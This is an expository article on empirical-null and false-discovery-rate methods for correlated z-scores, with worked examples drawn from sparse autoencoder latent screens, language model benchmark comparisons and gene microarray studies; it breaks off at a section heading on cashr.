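# Correlation artefacts and real effects in large screens of AI evaluation and interpretability results: empirical-null methods for correlated z-scores

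## Screens of thousands of tests in AI research

Large-scale hypothesis testing is the branch of statistics for studies with hundreds or thousands of simultaneous tests. It developed around the microarray, a device that measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. Geneticists who compared patients with healthy people found several thousand differences and had to decide which were real. AI researchers now face much the same decision when they compare many language models on many benchmarks, or search tens of thousands of a single model's internal features for those that track some property of a text.

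A study of this kind is a screen, in which the researcher computes one test statistic for each hypothesis and looks for real effects among them. This requires knowing how the statistics would be distributed if there were no real effects. The textbook assumption is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A researcher who runs a single test has little choice but to trust this assumption, but one who runs ten thousand can compare the curve with a histogram of the statistics, and sometimes it clearly doesn't fit.

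### From a difference to a z-score

A single screen might test 10,000 latents from a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, its activations, and a single number in a list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Its training minimises the squared error in reconstructing the original list from the longer one, plus a penalty on the total size of the longer list's entries (Enkhbayar, 2025, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*). Each entry of the longer list is a latent, and many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or a grammatical structure.

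Suppose a researcher wants to know which latents track sentiment and runs the model on 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews. One latent has a mean activation of 0.42 on the positive reviews and 0.34 on the negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. The difference is 0.08. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the researcher drew new samples of reviews, is √(0.5²/500 + 0.5²/500), or about 0.032. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score of about 2.5.

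If the latent had the same mean in both classes, its z-score would approximately follow the standard normal distribution, which is called the theoretical null. The approximation is worse for a latent that is active on only a few of the reviews. Under the theoretical null, 5% of z-scores land more than 1.96 from zero. The p-value is the probability that a no-effect z-score would land at least as far from zero as the observed one. For this latent, it is about 0.011.

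Researchers often rank raw differences without dividing them by their standard errors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders with roughly 16,000 to one million latents and ranked the latents by the raw difference in mean activation between two classes of prompts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The eight latents with the largest differences included one that responds to mentions of living rooms and one whose automatically generated description concerns the objects and materials of scientific experiments. The second may rank this high by chance or because of a quirk of the sentences in the dataset. The ranking can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't measure how much the differences would vary by chance.

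An "effect" in such a screen is only a difference in averages, so even a perfect list of real differences would not show which ones cause a model's behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that researchers find latents by correlations, class-mean differences or per-latent tests and then use them to change what a model does. In one of their examples, switching off the top-ranked latent barely shifted the model's answer, while switching off the latent ranked 23rd shifted it clearly.

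Benchmark comparisons also produce z-scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger imagined pool, so the gap between two models has a standard error and therefore a z-score. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference question by question. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A alone is right on 120, B alone is right on 80, and on the rest they are both right or both wrong. The mean difference is 0.04, its standard error is about 0.014, and z is about 2.8. If the two accuracies were 70% and 66% and the researcher ignored the pairing, the standard error would be about 0.021 and z only about 1.9. Pairing helps because the models tend to find the same questions hard, and this shared difficulty cancels when one model's scores are subtracted from the other's.

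Comparing every pair among 100 models takes 4,950 comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied the paired calculation to more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and settings.

Probes are the third source. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. If a probe classifies 54% of 1,000 fresh test prompts correctly and guessing would get 50%, the standard error under guessing is about 0.016 and z is again about 2.5. A researcher who trains a probe for each combination of layer and property, with a long list of properties, also has a screen.

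### Why many tests produce false alarms

If none of the 10,000 latents had anything to do with sentiment, about 500 of them would still pass the 5% level, with z-scores beyond ±1.96, and the researcher could pick out the most readable of the 500 and write a plausible story about each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small demonstration using BERT, an early language model, with its weights set at random so that the network had learned nothing. (The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people.) The paper ran 300 film-review sentences through the network and correlated summaries of its activations, layer by layer, with the sentiment of the sentences. Some of the correlations passed the 5% level. The paper deliberately leaves out any correction for the number of tests, and describes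 these correlations as unlikely to survive one.

Even a handful of tests can produce false positives. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair differed significantly. Among the 15 pairs formed from six real models, 5 differed significantly before correction for multiple testing and 3 afterwards. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

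The oldest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole study, which is a sensible aim for 15 pairs of models. For 10,000 latents, it means ignoring every z-score between about −4.6 and 4.6, which would miss many real effects.

### The false discovery rate

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a less strict target. A discovery is any hypothesis that the researcher reports. The false discovery proportion is the share of discoveries in one screen that are false, or zero if there are no discoveries. Nobody can observe this proportion in a real screen. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its average over imagined repetitions of the screen. A researcher who accepts an FDR of 0.10 accepts that about a tenth of the discoveries will be false on average, though the proportion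 in any one screen may be well above or below that.

Their procedure takes m p-values and a chosen level q. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with the threshold i × q/m. The researcher then finds the last rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold and counts every result up to and including that rank as a discovery. The table below shows five invented z-scores with q = 0.10. Its last column is for a variation described later.

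| Rank | z-score | p-value, theoretical null | Threshold | p-value if the null has standard deviation 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.044 | 0.04 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 0.055 | 0.06 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The smallest and third-smallest p-values meet their thresholds, the second-smallest narrowly misses, and the two largest fail. The cutoff is therefore rank 3, which gives three discoveries, including the second hypothesis even though it missed its own threshold.

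Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as a running estimate of the false discovery proportion. If all five hypotheses had no effect, the expected number of p-values at or below 0.055 would be 5 × 0.055, or 0.275. There are three, so the estimated share of false discoveries is 0.275/3, about 0.09, which is within the limit of 0.10. Stopping at rank 2 would give 0.22/2, or 0.11, which is over the limit. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, the procedure keeps the FDR at or below q.

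### The two-groups model

An FDR of 0.10 describes a list as a whole. Neither it nor the p-value gives the chance that a particular latent on the list is a false alarm. Xiang and colleagues open with the example of a z-score of 3, whose p-value is about 0.0027, and note that the probability of "no effect" can't be calculated from that number alone. That probability also depends on how common real effects are and what z-scores they tend to produce.

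A screen can supply the missing information, because it contains thousands of similar cases. The usual framework is the two-groups model, which Efron (2008) sets out in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*. A share p₀ of the hypotheses, the null proportion, has no effect, and their z-scores follow a density f₀. The rest have real effects and follow another density, f₁. The histogram of the whole screen then approximates the mixture

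f(z) = p₀ f₀(z) + (1 − p₀) f₁(z).

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a hypothesis has no effect, given its z-score, is

fdr(z) = p₀ f₀(z) / f(z).

This is the local false discovery rate. The denominator comes straight from the histogram, so the researcher never has to guess at f₁.

Efron gives an example from a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, 17 of which had z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3. With a null proportion of 0.93 and the standard normal for f₀, the expected number of no-effect genes in that range is 2.68. Dividing 2.68 by 17 gives 0.16, so roughly one in six of the 17 genes is probably a false alarm. The researcher can assign that same chance to each gene only if there is no reason to tell them apart.

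The local rate is stricter than the FDR about the weakest members of a list. The FDR is an average over the whole list, so a strong discovery at z = 6 lowers the rate reported for everything on it, including a hypothesis that only just made the cut. Xiang and colleagues warn that anyone who reads the list-wide figure as confidence in a single discovery will be systematically too optimistic, often badly so. In the prostate data, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.10 reported 60 genes, while 51 had an estimated local rate of 0.20 or less, the cut-off that Efron prefers.

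### What depends on the null

Every calculation so far has used the null, f₀. It converts z-scores into p-values for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and it appears in the numerator of the local false discovery rate. Both methods compare an observed count with the count that no-effect hypotheses would produce, and the accuracy of that second count depends on how accurate f₀ is.

If the no-effect z-scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, the p-values would be those in the last column of the table, and only one of the three discoveries would remain. In the prostate example, the expected number of no-effect genes with z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3 would rise from 2.68 to about 10.7, and the estimated share of false alarms from 0.16 to 0.63. (Efron's estimate for those data was 1.06, close enough to 1 to leave the original figures believable.) In a screen of 10,000 latents with no effects, the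 theoretical null predicts 27 z-scores beyond ±3. With a standard deviation of 1.2 there would be about 124, and a researcher who relied on the theoretical null would conclude that nearly a hundred latents had real effects.

Efron examined a study of 3,226 genes that compared breast cancer patients who had a BRCA1 mutation with patients who had a BRCA2 mutation. The central hump of the histogram of z-scores was much wider than the standard normal. Using the theoretical null, Efron got 107 discoveries from the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.10. When he replaced it with an empirical null, here a normal curve fitted to the middle of the histogram, there were none. In an HIV study of 7,680 genes, the hump was narrower than the standard normal, and the same replacement raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

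Wang compared models that differed only in the random seed of their training run, so one might expect no real differences between them. More pairs were significant than the theoretical null predicts on the benchmark nq, and fewer were on HellaSwag. The surplus could reflect real differences because, as Wang notes, an unlucky seed can make a training run fail outright. The shortage is harder to explain that way, since real differences add significant pairs rather than remove them. But pairs that share a model also share its noise, and the resulting correlation can widen or narrow the histogram of z-scores even when there are no real effects.

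So before reporting anything, a researcher who finds a histogram wider than the theoretical null has to decide whether the screen contains many real effects or the null is wrong.

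## How correlation changes the shape of a z-score histogram

Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, used gene activity measurements from 119 human liver samples to show how far correlation alone can distort a histogram. They drew two random groups of five samples and computed a z-score for the difference between the groups for each of 10,000 genes. Because the groups were random, no gene had a real effect. They repeated the draw 10,000 times.

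Averaged over all the repetitions, the z-scores followed the standard normal distribution closely, but within a single repetition they often didn't. Some histograms were clearly wider than the theoretical null, and others were narrower or lopsided. Sun and Stephens call the widening pseudo-inflation and the narrowing pseudo-deflation. To check that correlation was responsible, they drew a new pair of groups for every gene separately, which removed the correlation between genes and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. The results were then indistinguishable from those for independent normal numbers.

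### One shared factor

Suppose that none of the 10,000 latents in the previous section's sentiment screen tracks sentiment, but that the 500 positive reviews happen to be a little longer than the 500 negative ones. Latents that are more active on long texts will have slightly higher averages on the positive reviews, and those more active on short texts will have slightly lower ones. The chance difference in length therefore shifts thousands of z-scores at once, some up and some down.

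The simplest model of this situation is

zᵢ = bᵢU + √(1 − bᵢ²) eᵢ.

Here U is the shared factor, the chance imbalance in length, scaled to be standard normal over repeated samples of reviews. The loading bᵢ measures how strongly U moves latent i, and eᵢ is the latent's own noise, also standard normal and independent of U and of the other latents' noise. The square root keeps the variance of each z-score at bᵢ² + (1 − bᵢ²) = 1, so every z-score follows the theoretical null over repeated screens. The correlation between z-scores i and j is bᵢbⱼ.

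But a single screen has only one sample of reviews and therefore only one value of U. Call it u. Once u is fixed, the z-score of latent i has mean bᵢu and variance 1 − bᵢ². If the positive and negative loadings balance, the histogram keeps its centre at zero, and its variance is the average of (bᵢu)² + 1 − bᵢ² over all the latents:

variance = 1 + mean(b²) × (u² − 1).

The histogram is wider than the theoretical null only if u is above 1 or below −1, which happens in about 32% of screens. In the other 68% it is narrower. If u is zero, for instance, the reviews are perfectly balanced in length, so the factor contributes nothing and only the latents' own noise is left, with a variance below 1. Over many screens u² averages 1, so the wide and narrow histograms cancel out, which is why the z-scores of Sun and Stephens looked right on average.

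Suppose half the loadings are 0.4 and half are −0.4. Any two z-scores then have a weak correlation of 0.16 or −0.16. If u = 2, the variance is 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 1.48 and the standard deviation is 1.22. Half the z-scores are centred on 0.8 and half on −0.8, and the two groups overlap so much that the histogram has a single peak at zero. About 160 of the 10,000 no-effect z-scores exceed 2.5, compared with 62 under the theoretical null and 32 if u = 0.

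The table below gives the expected number of no-effect z-scores above several thresholds for u = 2. The last column gives the expected number for a normal curve with the same standard deviation as the factor model.

| Threshold | Theoretical null | Factor model, u = 2 | Normal curve, standard deviation 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 668 | 1,143 | 1,088 |
| 2.5 | 62 | 160 | 199 |
| 3.5 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 20 |
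| 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

The factor model has more z-scores above 1.5 than the normal curve of equal width, but only about an eighth as many above 4.5. The shared factor can move a z-score by at most 0.8 in either direction, and the rest must come from the latent's own noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.92. Most of the surplus is therefore in the shoulders of the histogram, at moderate distances from zero. The tail is still slightly heavier than under the theoretical null, since the figure of 0.14 above 4.5 is four times as large. A researcher who used Bonferroni's threshold of about 4.6 would rarely get a false positive in such a screen, but one who estimated a false discovery rate from the z-scores around 2.5 would be badly misled.

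### Loadings of the same sign

Balanced loadings are a special case. In general the variance of the histogram is

1 − mean(b²) + u² × var(b),

where var(b) is the variance of the loadings across the hypotheses. A shared factor therefore widens the histogram only to the extent that it affects different hypotheses differently.

If every loading is the same, var(b) is zero, so the factor shifts all the z-scores together and the histogram is narrower than the theoretical null whatever the value of u. With all the loadings at 0.4 and u = 2, the histogram is centred at 0.8 and has a standard deviation of 0.92. About 318 no-effect z-scores land above 2.5 and about two land below −2.5. Something like this could happen when a researcher compares one model with a thousand others on the same benchmark, because any luck that model had with the questions shifts every comparison in the same direction.

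Many screens probably fall between these cases. If the loadings have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the histogram shifts with u but widens only when u is beyond ±1.8, which happens in about 7% of screens. A researcher who looks only for excess width would miss most of this distortion.

### Efron's root-mean-square correlation

Real screens have many factors, and nobody knows the loadings. A result Efron published in 2007 avoids this problem by reducing the whole pattern of correlations to one number, the root-mean-square correlation α. It is the square root of the average squared correlation over all pairs of z-scores. In the example with loadings of 0.4 and −0.4, α is 0.16. In the breast cancer study described earlier, which has more than five million pairs of genes, the correlations averaged about zero, and Efron estimated from the gene measurements that α was 0.153.

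The result concerns the counts in the bars of the histogram. Take m no-effect z-scores whose correlations average about zero, sort them into narrow bins of width Δ, and write φ for the standard normal density. The covariance between the counts in the bins centred at x and x′ is approximately

(covariance if the z-scores were independent) + (mΔα)² w(x) w(x′),

with w(x) = (x² − 1) φ(x)/√2.

The function w is negative between −1 and 1, zero at those two points and positive beyond them, with peaks near ±1.7. Efron called it wing-shaped. Because the same function appears for both bins, the counts in the two wings tend to rise together while the counts in the centre fall, or the reverse.

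As a screen grows, the variation from the independent part of the covariance shrinks relative to the expected count, but the variation from the correlated part does not. In a screen of 10,000 no-effect z-scores, the bin from 2.4 to 2.6 has an expected count of 35. Independent z-scores would give that count a standard deviation of about 6. With α = 0.16, correlation contributes a standard deviation of about 21. In a screen of a million z-scores, the expected count is about 3,500. The independent part falls from 17% of the expected count to less than 2%, while the correlated part stays at about 59%. Testing more latents on the same reviews makes the histogram smoother but no closer to the theoretical null.

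Since the correlated part has only one shape, a single random number can describe its size and sign in a given screen. This number is Efron's dispersion variable A, which has mean 0 and standard deviation α. The histogram of no-effect z-scores is approximately φ(x) + A w(x), where w(x) is that shape. Its variance is 1 + √2 A, so a positive A widens the histogram (pseudo-inflation) and a negative A narrows it (pseudo-deflation). In the one-factor model with balanced loadings, A equals mean(b²)(u² − 1)/√2, or about 0.34 in the example with u = 2.

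A typical size for A in the breast cancer data is 0.153. Efron calculates that this value raises the standard deviation of the no-effect z-scores only to 1.10 but more than doubles the expected number below −3.

The effect on false discovery rates is just as large. The share of no-effect z-scores above 2.5 is about 0.0062 + 0.031A. Out of 10,000 no-effect z-scores, that is 16 if A is −0.15 and 109 if A is 0.15. The estimated FDR above 2.5 is this number divided by the observed count of all z-scores above 2.5, so it changes in the same proportion, about sevenfold. If the theoretical null gives a list an FDR of 0.10, the estimate would instead be 0.025 with A at −0.15 and 0.175 with A at 0.15. Neither value of A is unusual in a screen with correlations like those in the breast cancer data.

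With one factor, the distribution of A is also very lopsided. A can't fall below −0.71α, its value when u = 0, but it has no upper limit. Narrowing is therefore common and mild, while widening is rarer but can be severe. With several unrelated factors, the split between narrowing and widening becomes more even, because one factor's large value can offset another's small one.

### Schwartzman's series

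Efron's A describes a change in width. Schwartzman (2010), in *Comment*, a discussion of a later article by Efron, gave a fuller description that also covers shifts, skew and finer changes of shape. It assumes that each pair of z-scores follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, which is weaker than assuming that all of them are jointly normal. For a large number of no-effect z-scores, the histogram is then approximately

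f(z) = φ(z) + W₁ φ′(z) + W₂ φ″(z)/√2 + W₃ φ‴(z)/√6 + …,

where the term of order k is Wₖ times the k-th derivative of the normal density, divided by √(k!). The coefficients W₁, W₂ and so on are random numbers with mean zero that take new values in each screen. The variance of Wₖ is the average of ρᵏ over all pairs of z-scores, where ρ is the correlation of a pair.

The first derivative shifts the histogram sideways. The second is Efron's wing-shaped function, φ″(z) = (z² − 1)φ(z), and its coefficient W₂ is the same quantity as A. The third adds skew, and the fourth moves z-scores between the centre, the shoulders and the tails. Researchers can estimate the coefficients from the histogram, and the correlated-noise null in the next section relies on this.

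High powers of a small correlation are tiny, so a few terms are usually enough. With correlations of 0.16 and −0.16 in equal numbers, the odd powers average to zero, W₂ has a standard deviation of 0.16, and W₄ has one of about 0.026. In the example with u = 2, the normal density plus the second term gives 167 no-effect z-scores above 2.5, and adding the fourth term lowers the count to 160, the exact answer. When all loadings are 0.4, every correlation is 0.16 and W₁ has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the first term dominates and produces the sideways shift seen earlier.

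Because the variances are averages over all pairs, weak correlation everywhere can distort the histogram more than strong correlation in a few places. Sun and Stephens give an extreme example in which the z-scores come in perfectly correlated pairs, and separate pairs are independent. With 10,000 z-scores, each is correlated with only one of the other 9,999, so the average of ρᵏ is 1/9,999 for every k, and α is only 0.01. The histogram is that of 5,000 independent z-scores with every bar doubled in height, so it looks almost exactly normal.

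Larger clusters of correlated latents can change the histogram's width more. Suppose the 10,000 latents formed 100 clusters of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each cluster and none between clusters. The correlations inside the clusters are much stronger than 0.16, but about 99% of pairs are uncorrelated, so α is about 0.05. A typical positive value of A would raise the histogram's standard deviation to only about 1.035. The simulations in *Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation include sample size, correlation* are consistent with this. Larger blocks of correlated genes made A vary more from one simulated study to the next but left its average essentially unchanged.

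Splitting one factor into many also reduces the distortion. If ten unrelated factors of equal strength together accounted for the same 16% of each z-score's variance as the single factor, α would fall from 0.16 to about 0.05. A large distortion requires a few factors that affect most of the hypotheses. A researcher who inspects only the most strongly correlated pairs of latents could easily overlook such factors, because they may not make any single pair strikingly correlated.

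The series also explains the short tails in the table above. Each term is a polynomial multiplied by the normal density, which falls so fast that even the higher terms add little far from zero. For example, Sun and Stephens found that the central part of one liver histogram resembled a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.6. Ten thousand independent draws from that curve would produce about 43 p-values below Bonferroni's threshold, but the actual screen had none.

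### How wide can correlation alone make a histogram?

Efron had used a study of leukaemia patients as a leading example of correlation distorting a histogram, but Schwartzman drew a different conclusion from the series. Correlation can widen a histogram only so far before giving it a second peak, so a wide histogram with a single peak "may be indication of the presence of true signal", as Sun and Stephens quote the argument.

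The limit is easy to derive for a histogram without shift or skew if one drops the terms from the fourth onwards, as Schwartzman did. What remains is

f(z) = φ(z) [1 + c(z² − 1)], with c = A/√2,

and its variance is 1 + 2c. As c increases, z-scores move from the centre to the wings and the top of the curve flattens. Once c passes 1/3, the centre sinks below its surroundings and the curve has two peaks. The widest curve with one peak therefore has a variance of 5/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.3. The example with loadings of 0.4 and −0.4 has almost exactly the same limit. Its two humps separate once u exceeds about 2.3, when the standard deviation is 1.30.

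Sun and Stephens obtained a slightly higher limit by asking when the full series can produce an exactly normal curve with variance σ². Its coefficients must be proportional to powers of σ² − 1, apart from a factor that shrinks slowly. If σ² is greater than 2, they grow without bound, whereas correlation normally makes the later coefficients very small. Sun and Stephens conclude that correlation is unlikely to produce a normal curve with a standard deviation above √2, or about 1.4. The normal null they fitted to the leukaemia data had a standard deviation of 1.58, which they consider almost certainly too large.

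The one-factor model can exceed both limits, because Schwartzman's depends on dropping the later terms and the one from Sun and Stephens applies only to an exactly normal shape. Suppose the loadings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, excluding the roughly 1% of values beyond ±1, which no loading can take. If u = 3, the histogram of no-effect z-scores has a standard deviation of about 1.5. It still has one peak rather than two, because the loadings now vary smoothly from latent to latent.

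In a screen of 10,000 latents with no effects, this would put about 300 z-scores beyond ±3, when the theoretical null predicts 27. Since 27/300 is below 0.10, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.10 would report all of these latents and some others, and every discovery would be false. The tails would still be short, with fewer than one z-score expected above 4.5, compared with 11 for a normal curve of the same width.

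It would also be rare, because a value of u beyond ±3 occurs in about one screen in 370. With these loadings, the histogram's standard deviation exceeds 1.3 in about one screen in 55 and 1.4 in about one in 200. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* reports failures that were also rare but severe. It tested about 610,000 datasets, simulated and real, of DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, in which no hypothesis had a real effect. In more than 95% of cases, the correction for multiple testing correctly left no findings. In some of the remaining cases, when the features were correlated, false findings made up as much as 20% of all the features tested.

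Schwartzman's argument is therefore better read as a statement about what correlation is likely to do than as a rule about what it can do. Its strength in a particular screen depends on α, which a researcher can often estimate from the underlying data. With α = 0.153, as in the breast cancer study, a standard deviation of 1.3 requires A to be about 0.49, more than three times its typical size. With α = 0.4, the same width would not be unusual.

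Real effects can also widen a histogram in a way that looks like correlation. *Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation include sample size, correlation* estimated A in simulated gene studies and found that it was almost always positive and rose with the share of genes that had real differences. On Efron's account, a positive A should mean that correlation was widening the null, but the paper attributes the widening to the genes with real differences, not to correlation. An estimate of A from a histogram that contains real effects partly measures those effects, so it can't show whether they or correlation made the histogram wide.

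The histogram's tails can help to separate real effects from correlation. Suppose there is no correlation and 10% of the latents have real effects, whose sizes in z-score units are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The histogram's standard deviation is then 1.18, close to the 1.22 of the correlated example, and about 188 z-scores land above 2.5, compared with 160 in that example. But 22 of the 188 land above 4.5, where the correlated screen would usually have none.

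Small effects spread across all the latents are much harder to recognise. If every latent had a real effect and the effect sizes had a standard deviation of about 0.7, the histogram would be exactly the normal curve in the last column of the table. In a screen of 10,000 latents, it would differ from the correlated histogram by about 40 z-scores above 2.5, a dozen above 3.5 and perhaps one above 4.5.

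A histogram can also be wide and single-peaked when there are no real effects and the tests are uncorrelated. Both limits assume that each no-effect z-score individually follows the standard normal distribution, which fails if the standard errors are too small. Suppose the film reviews came in groups of five, with each group covering one film and sharing the same sentiment, and a latent's activations had a correlation of 0.3 within each group. A researcher who treated the reviews as independent would underestimate the variance of every difference by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The no-effect z-scores would then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 in every such screen, with the long tails of a normal curve, and anyone who applied Schwartzman's argument to the histogram would mistake the extra width for real effects.

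## Fitting a null distribution to correlated z-scores

When the theoretical null doesn't fit, a researcher can try to estimate a better one from the same histogram. This is difficult because the z-scores from tests with no real effect aren't labelled. Efron (2004), in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, addressed this by assuming that real effects are rare and mostly produce z-scores far from zero. If so, nearly all the z-scores in the histogram's central peak come from tests with no real effect, and a normal curve fitted to the peak can serve as the empirical null.

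### A normal curve fitted to the centre

The logarithm of a normal density is a quadratic function, so the fit only requires a parabola. Suppose the no-effect z-scores have mean δ and standard deviation σ, and the null proportion is p₀. Near the centre, the logarithm of the histogram's height is then

log p₀ − log(σ√(2π)) − (z − δ)²/(2σ²).

The researcher smooths the histogram, takes logarithms and fits β₀ + β₁z + β₂z² by least squares to the central part, which for Efron was everything within 1.5 of the peak. Matching the coefficients gives

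σ = 1/√(−2β₂), δ = β₁σ², p₀ = σ√(2π) exp(β₀ + δ²/(2σ²)).

As a small example, suppose a screen of 10,000 latents has 415, 630 and 477 z-scores in the bins of width 0.2 centred at −1, 0 and 1. Dividing these counts by 10,000 × 0.2 gives heights of 0.2075, 0.315 and 0.2385, whose logarithms are −1.573, −1.155 and −1.433. The parabola through these points has β₀ = −1.155, β₁ = 0.070 and β₂ = −0.348. The fitted null therefore has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 1.20, and the null proportion is 0.95.

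Efron's example was a study of 1,391 HIV patients that tested whether each of six drugs caused mutations at each of 74 sites in the virus. The central peak of the 444 z-scores had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. In the bin around −3, the smoothed histogram had a height of 6.4 z-scores, compared with 0.6 predicted by the theoretical null and 3.9 by the fitted null. Switching to the fitted null therefore raised the estimated local false discovery rate there from 0.10 to 0.61. Across the study, it reduced the number of results with a local rate below 0.10 from 53 to 35.

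Fitting only the centre limits the influence of real effects. When Efron instead estimated the standard deviation from the 16th and 84th percentiles of the same data, the long tails raised it to 1.47. Real effects can also widen the central peak, but not by much if they are rare. If the theoretical null is correct, the fitted standard deviation can't exceed about 1.04 when at most 10% of hypotheses have effects, 1.11 when at most 20% do, and 1.22 when at most 30% do, whatever the sizes of the effects. A value of 1.20 therefore means that either nearly 30% of the drug–site combinations had real effects or the theoretical null was wrong.

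*Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007) added a second way of fitting the curve. The researcher assumes that real effects produce no z-scores in a fixed interval, such as −2 to 2, and finds the normal curve that makes the z-scores in that interval most likely. The locfdr software package includes both methods. Efron tried them on 100 simulated screens of 1,500 independent z-scores, 10% of which had real effects averaging 3. The fitted standard deviations averaged 1.02 for the parabola and 1.035 for the interval method, against a true value of 1, and typically varied by about 0.03 between screens. Both methods slightly overestimated the null proportion.

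A fitted normal curve works less well when correlation has changed the shape of the null. In the earlier example with loadings of 0.4 and −0.4 and u = 2, the distribution of no-effect z-scores has a standard deviation of 1.22, a flattened top and short tails. A parabola fitted to the flat top between −1.5 and 1.5 curves so little that it gives a standard deviation of 1.46 and an impossible null proportion of 1.11. Even if the null proportion is reduced to 1, the fitted curve predicts about 85 no-effect z-scores above 3.5, while the factor model produces 8. An analyst using the fitted curve would therefore mistake real effects in that region for false alarms.

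An estimated null proportion above 1 is a warning that the null has the wrong shape or width. Sun and Stephens got 1.08 from locfdr in a study of mouse hearts. The theoretical null can also give an estimate above 1 when the histogram is too narrow, as in the HIV gene study described earlier, where Efron got 1.18.

### Why the theoretical null can be wrong

Correlation between hypotheses is only one of Efron's reasons for replacing the theoretical null. A fitted normal curve deals with some of these problems better than others, because fitting can change the curve's centre and width but not its shape, and the same change applies to every hypothesis.

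| Cause | Effect on the null | What a fitted normal curve absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test assumptions, such as too few samples for a normal approximation | Wrong width or wrong tails | A change of width shared by all the hypotheses, but not unusual tails |
| Hidden covariates | Wider | Most of the effect, if the disturbances are roughly normal across hypotheses |
| Dependent samples | Wider or narrower | Most of the effect, if the dependence is similar for all hypotheses |
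| Correlated hypotheses | Shifted, skewed, wider or narrower | The shift and the central width, but not the skew or the short tails |
| Many tiny real effects | Wider | The extra width, by treating the tiny effects as null |

A hidden covariate is an unrecorded difference between the groups. In the sentiment screen, for example, the positive reviews might come from a different website with slightly different formatting. Each latent that responds to formatting would then have a difference that has nothing to do with sentiment. Suppose these unwanted differences follow a normal distribution across latents, with standard deviation τ, measured in standard deviations of a latent's activation on a single review. With n reviews in each class, the variance of the no-effect z-scores becomes

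1 + nτ²/2.

When n is 500, a τ of only 0.063 doubles the variance. Collecting more reviews from the same two websites makes the problem worse, because the chance variation shrinks while the formatting difference remains. With 5,000 reviews per class, the standard deviation would be 3.3.

Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this problem, since it also breaks the link between website and class. Efron notes that shuffling deals only with failed test assumptions. The researcher also can't tell from the histogram whether the extra width is noise. Efron suggests asking whether the differences would have the same values if somebody repeated the study. The formatting differences would recur in new reviews from the same two websites but not in reviews from other websites, so the answer depends on which reviews the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

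Dependent samples may explain much of the extra width in the breast cancer study. Its fitted null had a standard deviation of 1.58, while a typical distortion from correlated genes would have produced only about 1.10. Efron found that the first four of the eight BRCA2 microarrays were correlated with one another, as were the last four. The eight arrays therefore contained less information than eight independent ones, and the standard errors were too small.

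In the HIV gene study, dependence may have had the opposite effect. Arrays 1, 3, 5 and 7 were correlated, as were arrays 2, 4, 6 and 8. Arrays 1 to 4 came from HIV-negative people and arrays 5 to 8 from HIV-positive people, so each group had two arrays from each cluster, and the shared noise cancelled in the comparison. This would narrow the histogram, consistent with the fitted standard deviation of 0.75. But Efron calculated that correlation between the genes could have produced the same narrowing. The fitted curve corrects the width in either case but doesn't identify the cause.

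The right null also depends on whether a researcher wants to find tiny real effects. For the drug-mutation study, Efron estimated that about 61% of the true effects were zero, 29% were small and 11% were large. If the small effects count as real, the theoretical null is correct and about 174 of the 444 drug–site combinations have an effect. If they count as null, the null has a mean of −0.34 and a standard deviation of 1.19, almost exactly the values from the central fit. Testing against the empirical null therefore identifies hypotheses that stand out from the majority, which may not be the same as those with nonzero effects.

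The empirical null widens when there are many small effects, which can be an advantage in a screening study. If every latent differs at least slightly between positive and negative reviews, a large enough sample will make all of them significant under the theoretical null. Under the wider empirical null, only the few large effects remain significant. This makes the empirical null unsuitable for finding out how many latents carry any information about sentiment.

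### How cashr separates effects from noise

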